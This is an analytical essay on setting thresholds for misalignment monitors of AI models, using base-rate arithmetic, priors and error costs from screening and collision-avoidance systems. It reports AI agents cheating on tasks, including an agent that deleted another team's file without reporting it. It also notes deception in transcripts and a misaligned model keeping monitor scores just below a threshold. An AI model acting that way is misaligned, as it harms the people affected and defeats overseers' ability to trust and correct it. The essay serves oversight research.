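| Military recruits | 150 | 2.7% |
| Visitors to methadone clinics | 45,000 | 94% |

The rarest conditions produce stranger results. In the 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, considered a detector of plastic explosives in luggage with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. According to an estimate that Swets and colleagues cite, it would have raised 5 million false alarms for each true one. They do not state the base rate behind this estimate, but it follows from the formula:

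f (1 − p) / (s p) = 5,000,000

(1 − p) / p = 5,000,000 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 95,000,000

The estimate assumes about one bomb in 95 million bags. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of a bomb by 19, to only one in 5 million. Perfect sensitivity would only reduce the number of false alarms for each true one from 5 million to 4.75 million. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about one in 100 million. Yet Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high sensitivity and did not mention the false-positive rate.

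By a crude estimate, the share of TCAS advisories that prevent a collision is also low. Jet transports collide about once in 650 million flight hours. If TCAS makes collisions 62 times rarer, as in simulations where both aircraft carry it and both pilots obey, they would collide about once in 10 million hours without it. Pilots around Boston received a resolution advisory every 116 hours. At those rates, about one advisory in 90,000 prevents a collision. Airlines can tolerate this because a short climb is a minor disruption, which affects where the alarm threshold should be set.

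### How often AI agents cheat

There are now measured rates for one kind of misalignment, cheating (or reward hacking), in which an agent satisfies the checks on a task while violating its intent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case from the test. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

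Gray Swan's tracker lists the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The rate for Grok 4.7 was 50.9%, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese press report on the tracker.

Suppose a developer monitors such agents using a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. Over 100,000 runs, the formula gives these results. The last row shows an imaginary model that cheats once in 10,000 runs.

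| Model | Share of runs with cheating | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 45,810 | 491 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 3,690 | 959 | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 720 | 992 | 42% |
| Imaginary model | 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

With this detector, an alarm is more likely to be true than false only if the model cheats in more than about 1.1% of runs. A developer who trains a model to cheat less should therefore expect a smaller share of alarms to be true, even if the detector works as well as before.

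The illustrative detector is also better than most real tests. Its error rates correspond to a d-prime of 3.6. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns collect published d-primes for diagnostic tests in law, medicine and weather forecasting. Most of the values they list are between 1.0 and 2.0, and they note that values of 3.0 or more are rare. A detector with a d-prime of 2.0 and the same false-positive rate of 1% would catch only 37% of the cheating, and 23% of its alarms on GPT-6.2 Astra would be true.

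The base rates are uncertain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. At the low end of that interval, 52% of alarms would be true, and at the high end, 88% would be.

A larger problem is that test scenarios don't measure rates in ordinary use. Testers choose situations in which an agent has the opportunity and some reason to cheat, and many everyday tasks offer neither. Rates also vary enormously between tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.

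How often agents cheat also varies with their neighbours' behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) placed agents in networks of 256 where they could see their neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so a single base rate for the model would be wrong for both groups. With the illustrative detector, 99% of alarms would be true in the first group and 65% in the second.

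Scurich and colleagues built a spreadsheet for screening airport passengers that takes the base rate as an input, because they expect the share of low-risk passengers to differ by place and over time. An AI developer could likewise keep separate base rates for, say, coding tasks and customer service, and for agents working alone and agents working in teams.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents from ordinary use that users reported in public posts. A language model sorted them into categories and classed 217 as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and they can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each one.

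### Counting cheats with an imperfect detector

All these measurements are somewhat circular, because testers usually need a detector to count the cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model that reads everything an agent wrote and did. Its researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They describe the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, had people check every successful cheat that its tool reported, but warns that the tool may have missed others and that its figures are not an absolute claim about any model. Checking only the flagged transcripts removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cheating, so the resulting count is a minimum.

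If nobody checks the flags, a tester can still correct for both kinds of error. The share of transcripts flagged is s p + f (1 − p), so

p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the illustrative detector flags 1.7% of a model's transcripts. The formula gives a true cheating rate of 0.7/89, or about 0.8%. But if the false-positive rate is really 1.5%, the true rate is only 0.2%, and if it is 0.5%, the true rate is 1.3%. When cheating is rarer than false alarms, most flags are false alarms, so an error of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate can change the estimate more than threefold.

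*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on human inspectors or language-model judges, both of which Efroni considers unreliable. It adds loopholes to a well-known set of coding tasks so that a program can automatically tell whether an agent used one. This reliably counts one kind of cheating, but it misses cheating through loopholes that nobody planted, and the added loopholes may make agents cheat more than usual.

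### A flagged transcript and a misaligned model

Each case in these calculations was a single run, but someone deciding whether to release a model has to judge the model as a whole. It is easy to confuse the two. A model with no bad goal can still lie in a transcript, for instance because a user asked it to bluff. A misaligned model can also produce thousands of honest transcripts, since most conversations give it no reason to deceive.

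The confusion is most harmful when a model has produced many transcripts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 1,000 harmless transcripts yield about ten flags, and the probability that they yield none is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A developer who treated a single flag as proof of misalignment would therefore conclude that almost every harmless model is misaligned.

The number of flags is more informative. If the model is harmless and each transcript has the same independent chance f of a false alarm, the number of flags in n transcripts follows a binomial distribution, the one that also describes heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Its average and spread are

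average = n f = 10

standard deviation = √(n f (1 − f)) = 3.1

A harmless model would produce 12 or more flags about 30% of the time, 16 or more about 5%, and 20 or more about 0.3%, so 20 flags are a reason to investigate but 12 are unremarkable. The developer should also count how many models have taken the test. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models, and if all 78 were harmless and took this test, about four would reach 16 flags by chance.

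The developer may also be wrong about the false-positive rate, which often shifts from one model to another. If the rate is 2% on the new model's harmless transcripts, the developer should expect 20 flags. As a precaution, the developer can run the same 1,000 prompts through an older model that it has reason to trust. Say the detector flags ten of the older model's transcripts and 20 of the new one's. If the two models were equally prone to flags, each of the 30 flags would be as likely to come from one as from the other. The chance of at least 20 coming from the new model would then be the same as the chance of at least 20 heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin, which is 5%. This is much weaker evidence than the earlier 0.3%, because the developer no longer assumes that it knows the false-positive rate exactly.

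Both calculations treat the transcripts as independent, and they often aren't. In SHADE-Arena, for example, Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 700 runs from only 14 scenarios, an average of 50 runs for each. A monitor that mistakes a legitimate step in one scenario for sabotage could raise the same false alarm in run after run, all from one error. If the transcripts fall into groups of m, and flags within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the total grows by the factor

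1 + (m − 1) r

If 1,000 transcripts consist of 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The transcripts are then equivalent to about 208 independent ones, and the standard deviation rises from 3.1 flags to 6.9. Twenty flags is about one and a half standard deviations above the average, and a harmless model would get at least that many roughly 7% of the time.

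Correlation among the true cases causes a different problem. In another of Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of anyone's submissions, where 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record. A hundred cheating transcripts from one network may therefore all go back to one agent's idea. This doesn't cause false alarms about harmless models, but it makes a cheating rate measured on a few large networks far less certain than one measured on the same number of independent agents. A tester can get a more realistic margin of error by treating each network as one observation.

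### Priors for events without a track record

Even if a model produces so many flags that a harmless model would rarely match it, we can't calculate the probability that it is misaligned without estimating how common misalignment is among models and how a misaligned model would behave.

Suppose a misaligned model would deceive someone in 1% of its transcripts. The illustrative detector would then flag 1.89% of them, or about 19 in 1,000. Twenty flags are more probable for this model than for a harmless one by the factor

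(0.0189 / 0.01)^20 × (0.9811 / 0.99)^980 ≈ 48.5

The first term covers the 20 flagged transcripts and the second covers the 980 unflagged ones. If the odds that the model was misaligned were 1 to 99 before the test, they are now 48.5 to 99, a probability of 33%.

Radiologists can use records of millions of earlier patients to estimate the odds of cancer before screening, but AI developers have no such record for misalignment. Few highly capable models exist, and each is trained differently from its predecessors. Even a few dozen clean audits would be weak evidence that misalignment is rare. Suppose auditors who never made mistakes examined 30 comparable models and found no misalignment. If 10% of such models were misaligned, a sample of 30 would still contain no misaligned models about 4% of the time. As a rule of thumb, finding no instances in n cases rules out, with 95% confidence, only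 rates above about 3/n, and that assumes the next case resembles the earlier ones.

The base rate for a new model is therefore a prior, a judgement about how plausible misalignment is. Evidence can inform this judgement. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues remark that models rarely deceive spontaneously. But that is an observation about transcripts, and turning it into a probability that a particular model has a hidden goal requires further assumptions.

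Nuclear warning officers have faced this difficulty for decades. In nearly 70 years of intercontinental missiles, no country has used them in a nuclear attack. By the 3/n rule, this record is compatible with an annual chance of attack of up to about 4%, but also with one thousands of times smaller. In 1979, American officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America. At that rate, an annual chance of 4% would mean one real attack for about every 2,000 conferences, and an annual chance of 0.01% would mean one for every 780,000. We can't tell from the record of past attacks which figure is closer to the truth. The right prior also changes with events, so a warning during a crisis is more credible than the same warning in a quiet week.

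When nobody can defend a single prior, an analyst can report the conclusion for several. For a model with 20 flags in 1,000 transcripts, the results are as follows:

| Prior probability that the model is misaligned | Probability after 20 flags, if a misaligned model deceives in 1 of 100 transcripts | Probability after 20 flags, if it deceives in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 2.3% |
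| 10% | 84% | 20% |

Someone who starts at 10% and expects frequent deception should now believe the model is probably misaligned, while someone who starts at 0.1% should want more evidence, such as a second test of a different kind. The last column is lower because a model that deceives so rarely adds only about one flag to the ten false ones, which makes twenty flags 2.3 times as likely from such a model as from a harmless one. Counting flags is a poor way to find a model that rarely deceives, so the developer has to read the flagged transcripts.

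People can choose priors to suit themselves. A company that wants to release the model can start from 0.1% and announce a risk below 5%, while a critic can start from 10% and announce 84%, both with correct arithmetic. Reporting a range of priors only partly solves this, because someone also chooses the range. An analyst can reduce the problem by fixing the range, and the assumed behaviour of a misaligned model, before seeing any flags. Publishing the likelihood ratio separately also helps, because readers can apply it to their own priors. The analyst can then report the prior at which the conclusion changes. With a likelihood ratio of 48.5, anyone whose prior was above about 2% should conclude that the model is more likely misaligned than not. The company and the critic would then have to argue openly about whether the prior for a model of this kind should be above or below 2%.

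## Choosing the threshold from the costs of each error

Suppose the company and the critic agree that a model has a 33% chance of being misaligned. They still have to decide whether 33% is enough to act on. Doctors recall women for further tests when the chance of cancer is far below 50%, because missing a cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary X-ray. The right threshold therefore depends on the harm each kind of error does, as well as the base rate and the detector's accuracy.

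### The formula for the best threshold

Imagine that a screening clinic lowers its threshold slightly, so that its sensitivity rises by Δs and its false-positive rate by Δf. If a fraction p of the women have cancer, the average effect per woman screened is

gain = p × Δs × V_true

loss = (1 − p) × Δf × V_harmless

V_true is how much better it is to sound the alarm than to stay silent when a woman has cancer. V_harmless is how much better it is to stay silent when she doesn't. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss. But the ROC curve flattens as the threshold falls, so each further step finds fewer cancers for the same number of false alarms. The clinic should stop where the gain equals the loss, which is the point at which the slope of the curve is

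Δs / Δf = (1 − p) / p × V_harmless / V_true

Swets and colleagues trace this formula to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Its first factor is the odds against the condition, and its second is the ratio of what is at stake in a harmless case to what is at stake in a true one. The slope is also the likelihood ratio at the threshold, so the formula gives the strength of evidence at which to act. If harmless cases are twice as common as true ones and the stakes are equal, the best slope is 2. If harmless and true cases are equally common but twice as much is at stake in a true one, the best slope is 1/2.

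The same rule has a simpler form when a detector reports a probability. The clinic should act if the probability of cancer is at least

V_harmless / (V_harmless + V_true)

This version needs no separate term for the base rate because the probability already includes it. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) proves this version and applies it to a medical screening test in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the cutoff is one third. The paper also shows how poor calibration can undo the benefit. An overconfident model reports 23% for patients whose real chance of disease is 40%, so they fall below the cutoff. Few misalignment detectors produce a score that can be read as a probability, so a developer would usually have to calibrate the score before using this version.

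It is easy to overstate V_true by using the whole harm of a missed case. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, give American cost estimates from 1991 for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159, but a case that doctors detected still cost $4,361, so an alarm saved only the difference of $1,798. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct all-clear. With 12% of the people tested having lead poisoning, the best slope was

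0.88 / 0.12 × 105 / 1,798 = 0.43

which is a lenient threshold. If a disease has no effective treatment, V_true is close to zero however terrible the disease is, and the threshold should be strict. Similarly, an alarm about a misaligned model is worth only as much as the harm that the developer can prevent by knowing about it.

### A strict and a lenient mammogram reader

For the imaginary radiologist of Swets and colleagues, the strict threshold gives 80% sensitivity and 20% false positives, and the lenient one 95% and 50%. Which is better depends on where the radiologist works. In a general screening programme, perhaps 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. In the referral hospital that Swets and colleagues use for another calculation, 32% do. For 100,000 women, switching from the strict threshold to the lenient one has these effects:

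| | Screening programme | Referral hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 500 | 32,000 |
| Extra cancers found | 75 | 4,800 |
| Extra false alarms | 29,850 | 20,400 |
| Extra false alarms for each extra cancer | 398 | 4.25 |

The lenient threshold is better in the screening programme only if finding one more cancer is worth more than about 400 false alarms, but in the hospital it is better if finding one more is worth more than about four. Someone could therefore reasonably choose the strict threshold for the programme and the lenient one for the hospital while judging a missed cancer to be equally bad in both.

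Kaivanto and Steel find an even wider range for tuberculosis. They use a physician's 1971 estimate that the stakes in a true case are 400 times those in a harmless one, and assume a test with a d-prime of 1.

| Population | Cases per 100,000 | Best slope | Best false-positive rate | Sensitivity at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 5.0 | 2% | 14% |
| Romania, 2006 | 118 | 2.1 | 10% | 40% |
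| Lusaka province, Zambia, 2009 | 870 | 0.28 | 78% | 96% |

A test this weak is of little use at either end of the table. In the United States, the best threshold misses most cases, because detecting more would cause too many false alarms. In Lusaka, the best threshold flags almost everyone. Kaivanto and Steel assume that the costs of each error are the same in all three places only to isolate the effect of the base rate.

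### Fixing a tolerable false-positive rate

Many people who set alarms avoid the formula. They decide which false-positive rate they can tolerate, then look for the detector with the highest sensitivity at that rate. As Scurich and colleagues point out, this spares them from stating the costs of the errors. It is also practical for misalignment, because a developer can measure a false-positive rate using only harmless transcripts, without knowing the base rate or having a confirmed case of misalignment. The developer can also base the rate on how much reviewers can read. If they can read 200 flagged transcripts a day and a model produces 100,000, nearly all of them harmless, the false-positive rate has to stay below about 0.2%.

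But a fixed false-positive rate still implies a judgement about how bad each error is. A limit of 5% would be too lenient for tuberculosis screening in the United States and far too strict in Lusaka. For a test with a d-prime of 2, Kaivanto and Steel calculate that a 5% rate is best only if the right-hand side of the formula comes to 3.63. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, a true case must then have 275 times as much at stake as a harmless one, compared with only 2.5 times as much if one in ten is dangerous.

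*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares monitors for misalignment at three fixed false-positive rates. The first monitor below is a guard model, which looks for known kinds of bad behaviour. The other two combine it with one or two measures of how unusual the text is. These measures are perplexity, which is high if a language model assigns the text a low probability, and Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the model's internal representation of the text lies from typical ones.

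| Monitor | Sensitivity at 0.5% false positives | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

The monitor with all three parts is best at a rate of 1%, but the one without perplexity is clearly better at 2%. So a developer who picks a rate by convention may also pick the wrong monitor.

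Suppose the three-part monitor did equally well at catching a model that cheats in 0.8% of its runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's test. Over 100,000 runs, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would catch about 43 more cheats and add 992 false alarms, or 23 for each extra cheat. For a model that cheats once in 10,000 runs, it would add about 1,850 false alarms for each extra cheat. A developer who keeps the rate at 1% for both models is implicitly judging that catching one more cheat by the first model is not worth 23 more false alarms.

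Another shortcut is to choose the threshold at which sensitivity minus the false-positive rate is highest, as Scurich and colleagues do in an introductory example for airport security. This implicitly sets the slope to 1, which is right only if the stakes exactly offset the base rate. If one transcript in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous transcript must have 9,999 times as much at stake as a harmless one.

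### Recall rates in Britain and the United States

Radiologists in different countries look for the same disease with similar machines, but recall very different shares of the women they screen for further tests. *Comparison of screening mammography in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2003) analysed 5.5 million mammograms from the late 1990s. American women were twice as likely as British women to be recalled, according to UCSF's summary of the study, *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003). American surgeons also performed two to three times as many open biopsies, yet the two countries found similar numbers of cancers. Tanner reported for CBS News that, among women aged 50 to 54 having their first mammogram, one large American programme recalled 14.4% and the British one 7.6%.

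A later comparison found an even larger gap in recall rates between the United States and Denmark. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study finds higher breast recall rates in U.S. vs. Denmark* gives rates of 17.6% for first mammograms in the United States and 3 to 4% in two Danish programmes. The probability of detecting a cancer that had not yet caused symptoms was about the same in both countries.

More recent American and English figures still differ. RSNA's *Breast Tomosynthesis Improves Screening in Community Settings* (2023) reports that American radiologists judged 8.3% of examinations abnormal and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000, or about 13 false alarms for each cancer. In 2023–24 the English service recalled about 3.5% of women and found 8.6 cancers per 1,000, or about three false alarms for each cancer. The detection rates aren't directly comparable. England screens women only every three years,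 so more cancers can develop between mammograms, and American clinics generally start with younger women, who have less breast cancer.

The figures from the 1990s don't rule out a benefit from the extra American recalls. The American programme recalled 68 more women per 1,000 at the first mammogram. If finding a cancer is worth 400 false alarms, those recalls would need to find only 0.17 extra cancers per 1,000 women to be justified. Differences in the women's ages and risk factors could easily hide an effect that small.

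Comparisons within England avoid most of this problem. *An analysis of 11.3 million screening tests* (Blanks, Wallis and colleagues, 2018) compared 80 English screening units, with additional data from the Netherlands. It found that units detect increasingly fewer cancers as their recall rates fall below 4.6% of women at the first screening or 2.6% at later ones. The useful range also seems to have an upper limit. *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade* cites a model in which recalling 7% at the first screening and 4% at later ones is enough to find 99% of the cancers that English screening can detect. Higher rates mostly add low- and intermediate-grade changes that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so the extra true alarms also have a lower V_true than the others.

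The British programme in effect uses the simpler rule of a fixed limit on the recall rate. Its targets are below 7% for first screenings and below 5% for later ones (Sever, Pietrosanu and colleagues, 2014, *Breast screening mammograms*). Researchers can check that these limits make sense because they have measured how detection changes with the recall rate. Developers who fix a rate for a misalignment detector usually have no comparable measurements from ordinary use.

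Only part of the difference between the countries comes from the threshold. According to UCSF's summary, British radiologists had to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and American ones only 480. Greater skill would let British radiologists recall fewer women without missing more cancers. The researchers also suggest that American radiologists recall women on slight evidence because they fear lawsuits over missed cancers. Such a radiologist has much to lose from a miss, while the patient bears most of the harm from a false alarm. An AI company that sets its own threshold has the opposite incentive, because it pays for a delayed release itself, while other people may bear much of the harm from a missed case.

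### A collision alarm built from costs

TCAS issues advisories according to a large set of hand-written rules about time and distance. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers instead specified how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and how bad each outcome is, and a computer used this to work out when to issue an advisory.

They first divided the possible situations into up to 10 million states. Katz and colleagues explain that, in the version that gives vertical instructions, a state consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated horizontally. A probabilistic model of how one state leads to the next allows for random changes in the other aircraft's vertical speed and for differences in how long pilots take to respond.

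The engineers then assigned costs. A near collision has a very large cost. Issuing an advisory has a small one, and so does strengthening an advisory or reversing its direction. The aim in each state is to choose the action with the lowest total expected cost, counting everything that may happen later:

J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is an action such as "climb", "descend" or no advisory, and c is the immediate cost. The sum is the average cost of the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities.

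The computer solves this by dynamic programming, which works backwards in time. It begins at the moment of closest approach, where the cost of a state is high if the aircraft nearly collide and zero if they miss. It then steps back one second at a time. At each step, for every state, it adds the immediate cost of each action to the average cost of the states that may follow, and stores the action with the lowest total cost. This accounts for an enormous number of possible flight paths without examining them one by one. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the probabilities of the possible current states every second and uses the table to find the best action.

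When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude but still some way apart, the best action in the table is sometimes to wait, which surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. An early instruction to climb may be wrong if the other aircraft also drifts upwards, and within a few seconds it may be clear which aircraft will pass above.

For example, suppose a near collision has a cost of 1,000 and an advisory has a cost of 1. If the system issues an advisory now, a 0.2% risk of a near collision remains, so the expected cost is 1 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 3. If it waits a second, there is a 70% chance that the aircraft drift apart and need no advisory. Otherwise, it issues one then, leaving a 0.4% risk and an expected cost of 1 + 4 = 5. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so waiting is better. But if the delay raised the remaining risk to 2%, the expected cost of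 waiting would be 0.3 × 21 = 6.3, and the system should issue the advisory at once.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in 2012. In simulations, the risk ratio was 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS, so ACAS X left only about half as many near collisions. The engineers also replayed recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued advisories:

| Type of encounter | TCAS advisories | ACAS X advisories | Change |
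|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |
| Other | 36,792 | 29,144 | −21% |
| Total | 88,474 | 58,549 | −34% |

Kochenderfer and colleagues summarise these results as 40% fewer alerts overall and 38% more on parallel approaches, which differ slightly from the percentages calculated from their counts. ACAS X had both fewer near collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS, so it distinguished dangerous encounters from harmless ones more accurately, rather than just moving along TCAS's ROC curve.

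Parallel approaches were the exception because the engineers had left them out of the model, reasoning that they pose little risk unless someone makes a mistake. The computer therefore optimized the policy without accounting for these approaches, and the policy handled them worse than the old rules did. The engineers later developed a separate table for parallel approaches. It applies to one aircraft that the pilot selects, and the normal table still covers all others.

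*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning the costs in ACAS X over 15 months. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter its advisory changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft safely apart. The engineers raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. Early versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive ones that order a climb or descent, so the engineers added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. By the final round, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS in the same simulations, and issued at least 50% fewer alerts and 28% fewer disruptive ones.

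The engineers of ACAS X adjusted the costs of alerts and reversals until the system behaved in a way that pilots and regulators could accept, so those costs don't measure how bad an alert or a reversal is. This was possible because the engineers could test each change with a simulator and more than 100,000 real encounters. A developer could tune a misalignment detector in the same way using model organisms, but costs that suit the organisms might be wrong for a naturally misaligned model, as the costs in ACAS X were for parallel approaches.

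The finding about waiting applies to AI agents more directly. An agent that reads a firewall's settings may be about to sabotage it or to fix a fault, and its next few steps will often show which. A monitor can safely wait while the agent is only reading files, but it has to decide before the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting a backup or sending money.

### Separate thresholds for separate actions

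V_harmless depends on the response to the alarm, so it can change when the response does. Swets and colleagues note that a less invasive needle biopsy made false alarms in breast screening less harmful, so radiologists may have moved to a more lenient threshold even though the disease and the X-rays hadn't changed. They also point out that graded actions can have different thresholds on the same probability scale. TCAS and ACAS X have one threshold for a traffic advisory and a stricter one for a resolution advisory.

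The harm from a false alarm varies most in nuclear warning, where it depends on the response. A conference of duty officers takes a few minutes, so it makes sense to hold one even if the chance of a real attack is tiny. Ordering bomber crews to start their engines is more disruptive, and the other side may notice and put its own forces on alert. If the response is to launch missiles, a false alarm starts a nuclear war.

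A missed attack is catastrophic too, but that doesn't by itself justify a low threshold for launching. V_true is the difference that launching immediately would make if the attack were real. Launching would not save the cities that the incoming missiles were about to hit. It might save land-based missiles from destruction, but submarines at sea could still retaliate later. If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as waiting through a real attack, the President should be at least 99% certain before launching. Supporters of launching on warning can reply that having the option deters attacks, a benefit of the policy that a calculation about a single warning leaves out.

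AI developers can also respond to an alarm in several ways. They can ask people to examine a model more closely, restrict who can use it and for what, or halt its training. No one has published reliable estimates of what each response would cost or prevent, so the numbers below are assumptions. The unit is the cost of one closer review, and each row counts only what its action adds to the action in the row above.

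| Action | Added cost if the model is harmless | Added harm prevented if it is misaligned | Act if the probability of misalignment is above | Likelihood ratio needed if the prior is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer review | 1 | 100 | 1% | 10 |
| Restricted deployment | 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 100 |
| Training halt | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33% | 500 |

In the earlier example, a model had 20 flags in 1,000 transcripts, and the likelihood ratio was 48.5. With a prior of 0.1%, the probability of misalignment is 4.6%, which is enough for a closer review but not for restrictions. With a prior of 1%, it is 33%, which justifies restrictions and is borderline for a halt. With a prior of 10%, it is 84%, which justifies all three actions. A company that used one threshold for all three would have to either halt training on slight evidence or wait for strong evidence before taking a closer look.

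Thresholds can also vary with what an agent is about to do. *Removable Defects* (2026) analyses when an agent should act and when it should refer a decision to someone else. The best threshold falls as the stakes rise, and the paper describes a system as badly built if its threshold cannot change with the stakes. Suppose having a person check a payment costs $2, and an improper payment is lost completely. The person should check a $50 payment if the chance of wrongdoing is above 4%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above 0.04%. The paper also warns that the agent's own confidence may be the wrong quantity to put a threshold on, so the detector should be separate from the agent.

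A fixed threshold has another weakness if the person or system being monitored can learn it. Scurich and colleagues explain that at American airports, passengers with a low risk score are likely to get a quicker security check, but no score guarantees one. This is meant to stop attackers from finding a profile that always gets through. A misaligned model that learned a monitor's threshold might keep its scores just below it. To counter this, a developer could also review a random sample of transcripts below the threshold, with higher-scoring transcripts more likely to be chosen. This would use some of the reviewers' time on weaker evidence, so it is worthwhile only if the model is likely to learn the threshold.

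### When a miss could be catastrophic

As V_true grows, the best slope falls towards zero and the best threshold becomes more lenient. This supports, up to a point, the argument that alarms for misalignment should have a very low threshold because a missed case could be a catastrophe. But if someone treats the harm as infinite, the slope is exactly zero and the alarm should sound for every model whatever the evidence, so the developer would have no use for a detector.

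When the harm is finite, rarity raises the best threshold. If one model in a million would cause a catastrophe, and preventing it is worth a million false alarms, the two factors cancel and the best slope is about 1. That is the same threshold as for a condition that affects half of all cases and has equal stakes on both sides. A lower threshold is justified only if preventing the catastrophe is worth more than a million false alarms. The next table shows what happens as the harm grows, for a detector with a d-prime of 2.0, typical of good diagnostic tests, and for the better illustrative detector with a d-prime of 3.6. It assumes bell curves of equal width.

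| Total stakes in true cases, compared with harmless ones | d-prime of 2.0: false-positive rate and sensitivity | d-prime of 3.6: false-positive rate and sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16% and 84% | 4% and 96% |
| 10 times | 56% and 98% | 12% and 99% |
| 100 times | 90% and 99.95% | 30% and 99.9% |
| 1,000 times | 99% and over 99.99% | 55% and 99.99% |

The total stakes are the stakes in one case multiplied by how common such cases are. With the weaker detector, two people who disagree by a factor of ten about the harm of a catastrophe would choose thresholds that flag 16% and 56% of harmless models. Nobody can estimate the harm of an AI catastrophe or its probability to within a factor of ten. If the stakes are 100 times as high, the best policy is to flag nearly every model, and the detector adds little over reviewing them all. That policy may well be right if a flag leads to a closer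 review, but it is much harder to defend if a flag halts training.

The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful and assumes that people always act on alarms. But reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them. Suppose they act on 95% of alarms at the strictest threshold in the table and 75% at the next. The weaker detector would lead to action in 0.84 × 0.95 = 80% of true cases at the strictest threshold and 0.984 × 0.75 = 74% at the more lenient one. The lenient threshold would cause more false alarms and allow more catastrophes, so no estimate of the harm from a catastrophe could justify it. This objection is weaker when the response is automatic, such as blocking a payment until someone has checked it.

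The harm of a false alarm may also be greater than it seems. A long halt in training could delay medical research or let a less careful competitor take the lead. Anyone who counts remote catastrophes from a missed alarm has to count those from a false alarm too. The size of the worst outcome therefore can't determine the threshold without an estimate of how much a halt would change that outcome's probability, though this doesn't show that the two harms are equal.

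Better evidence reduces the number of catastrophes without increasing false alarms as much as lowering the threshold would. *Removable Defects* argues that this can take surprisingly few resources. To survive events of severity L, a system has to reduce its miss rate roughly in proportion to 1/L, but the resources needed to run a detector that good grow only with the logarithm of L. This is because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. If one check multiplies the odds that an AI is misaligned rather than harmless by ten, three independent checks with the same result multiply them by 1,000.

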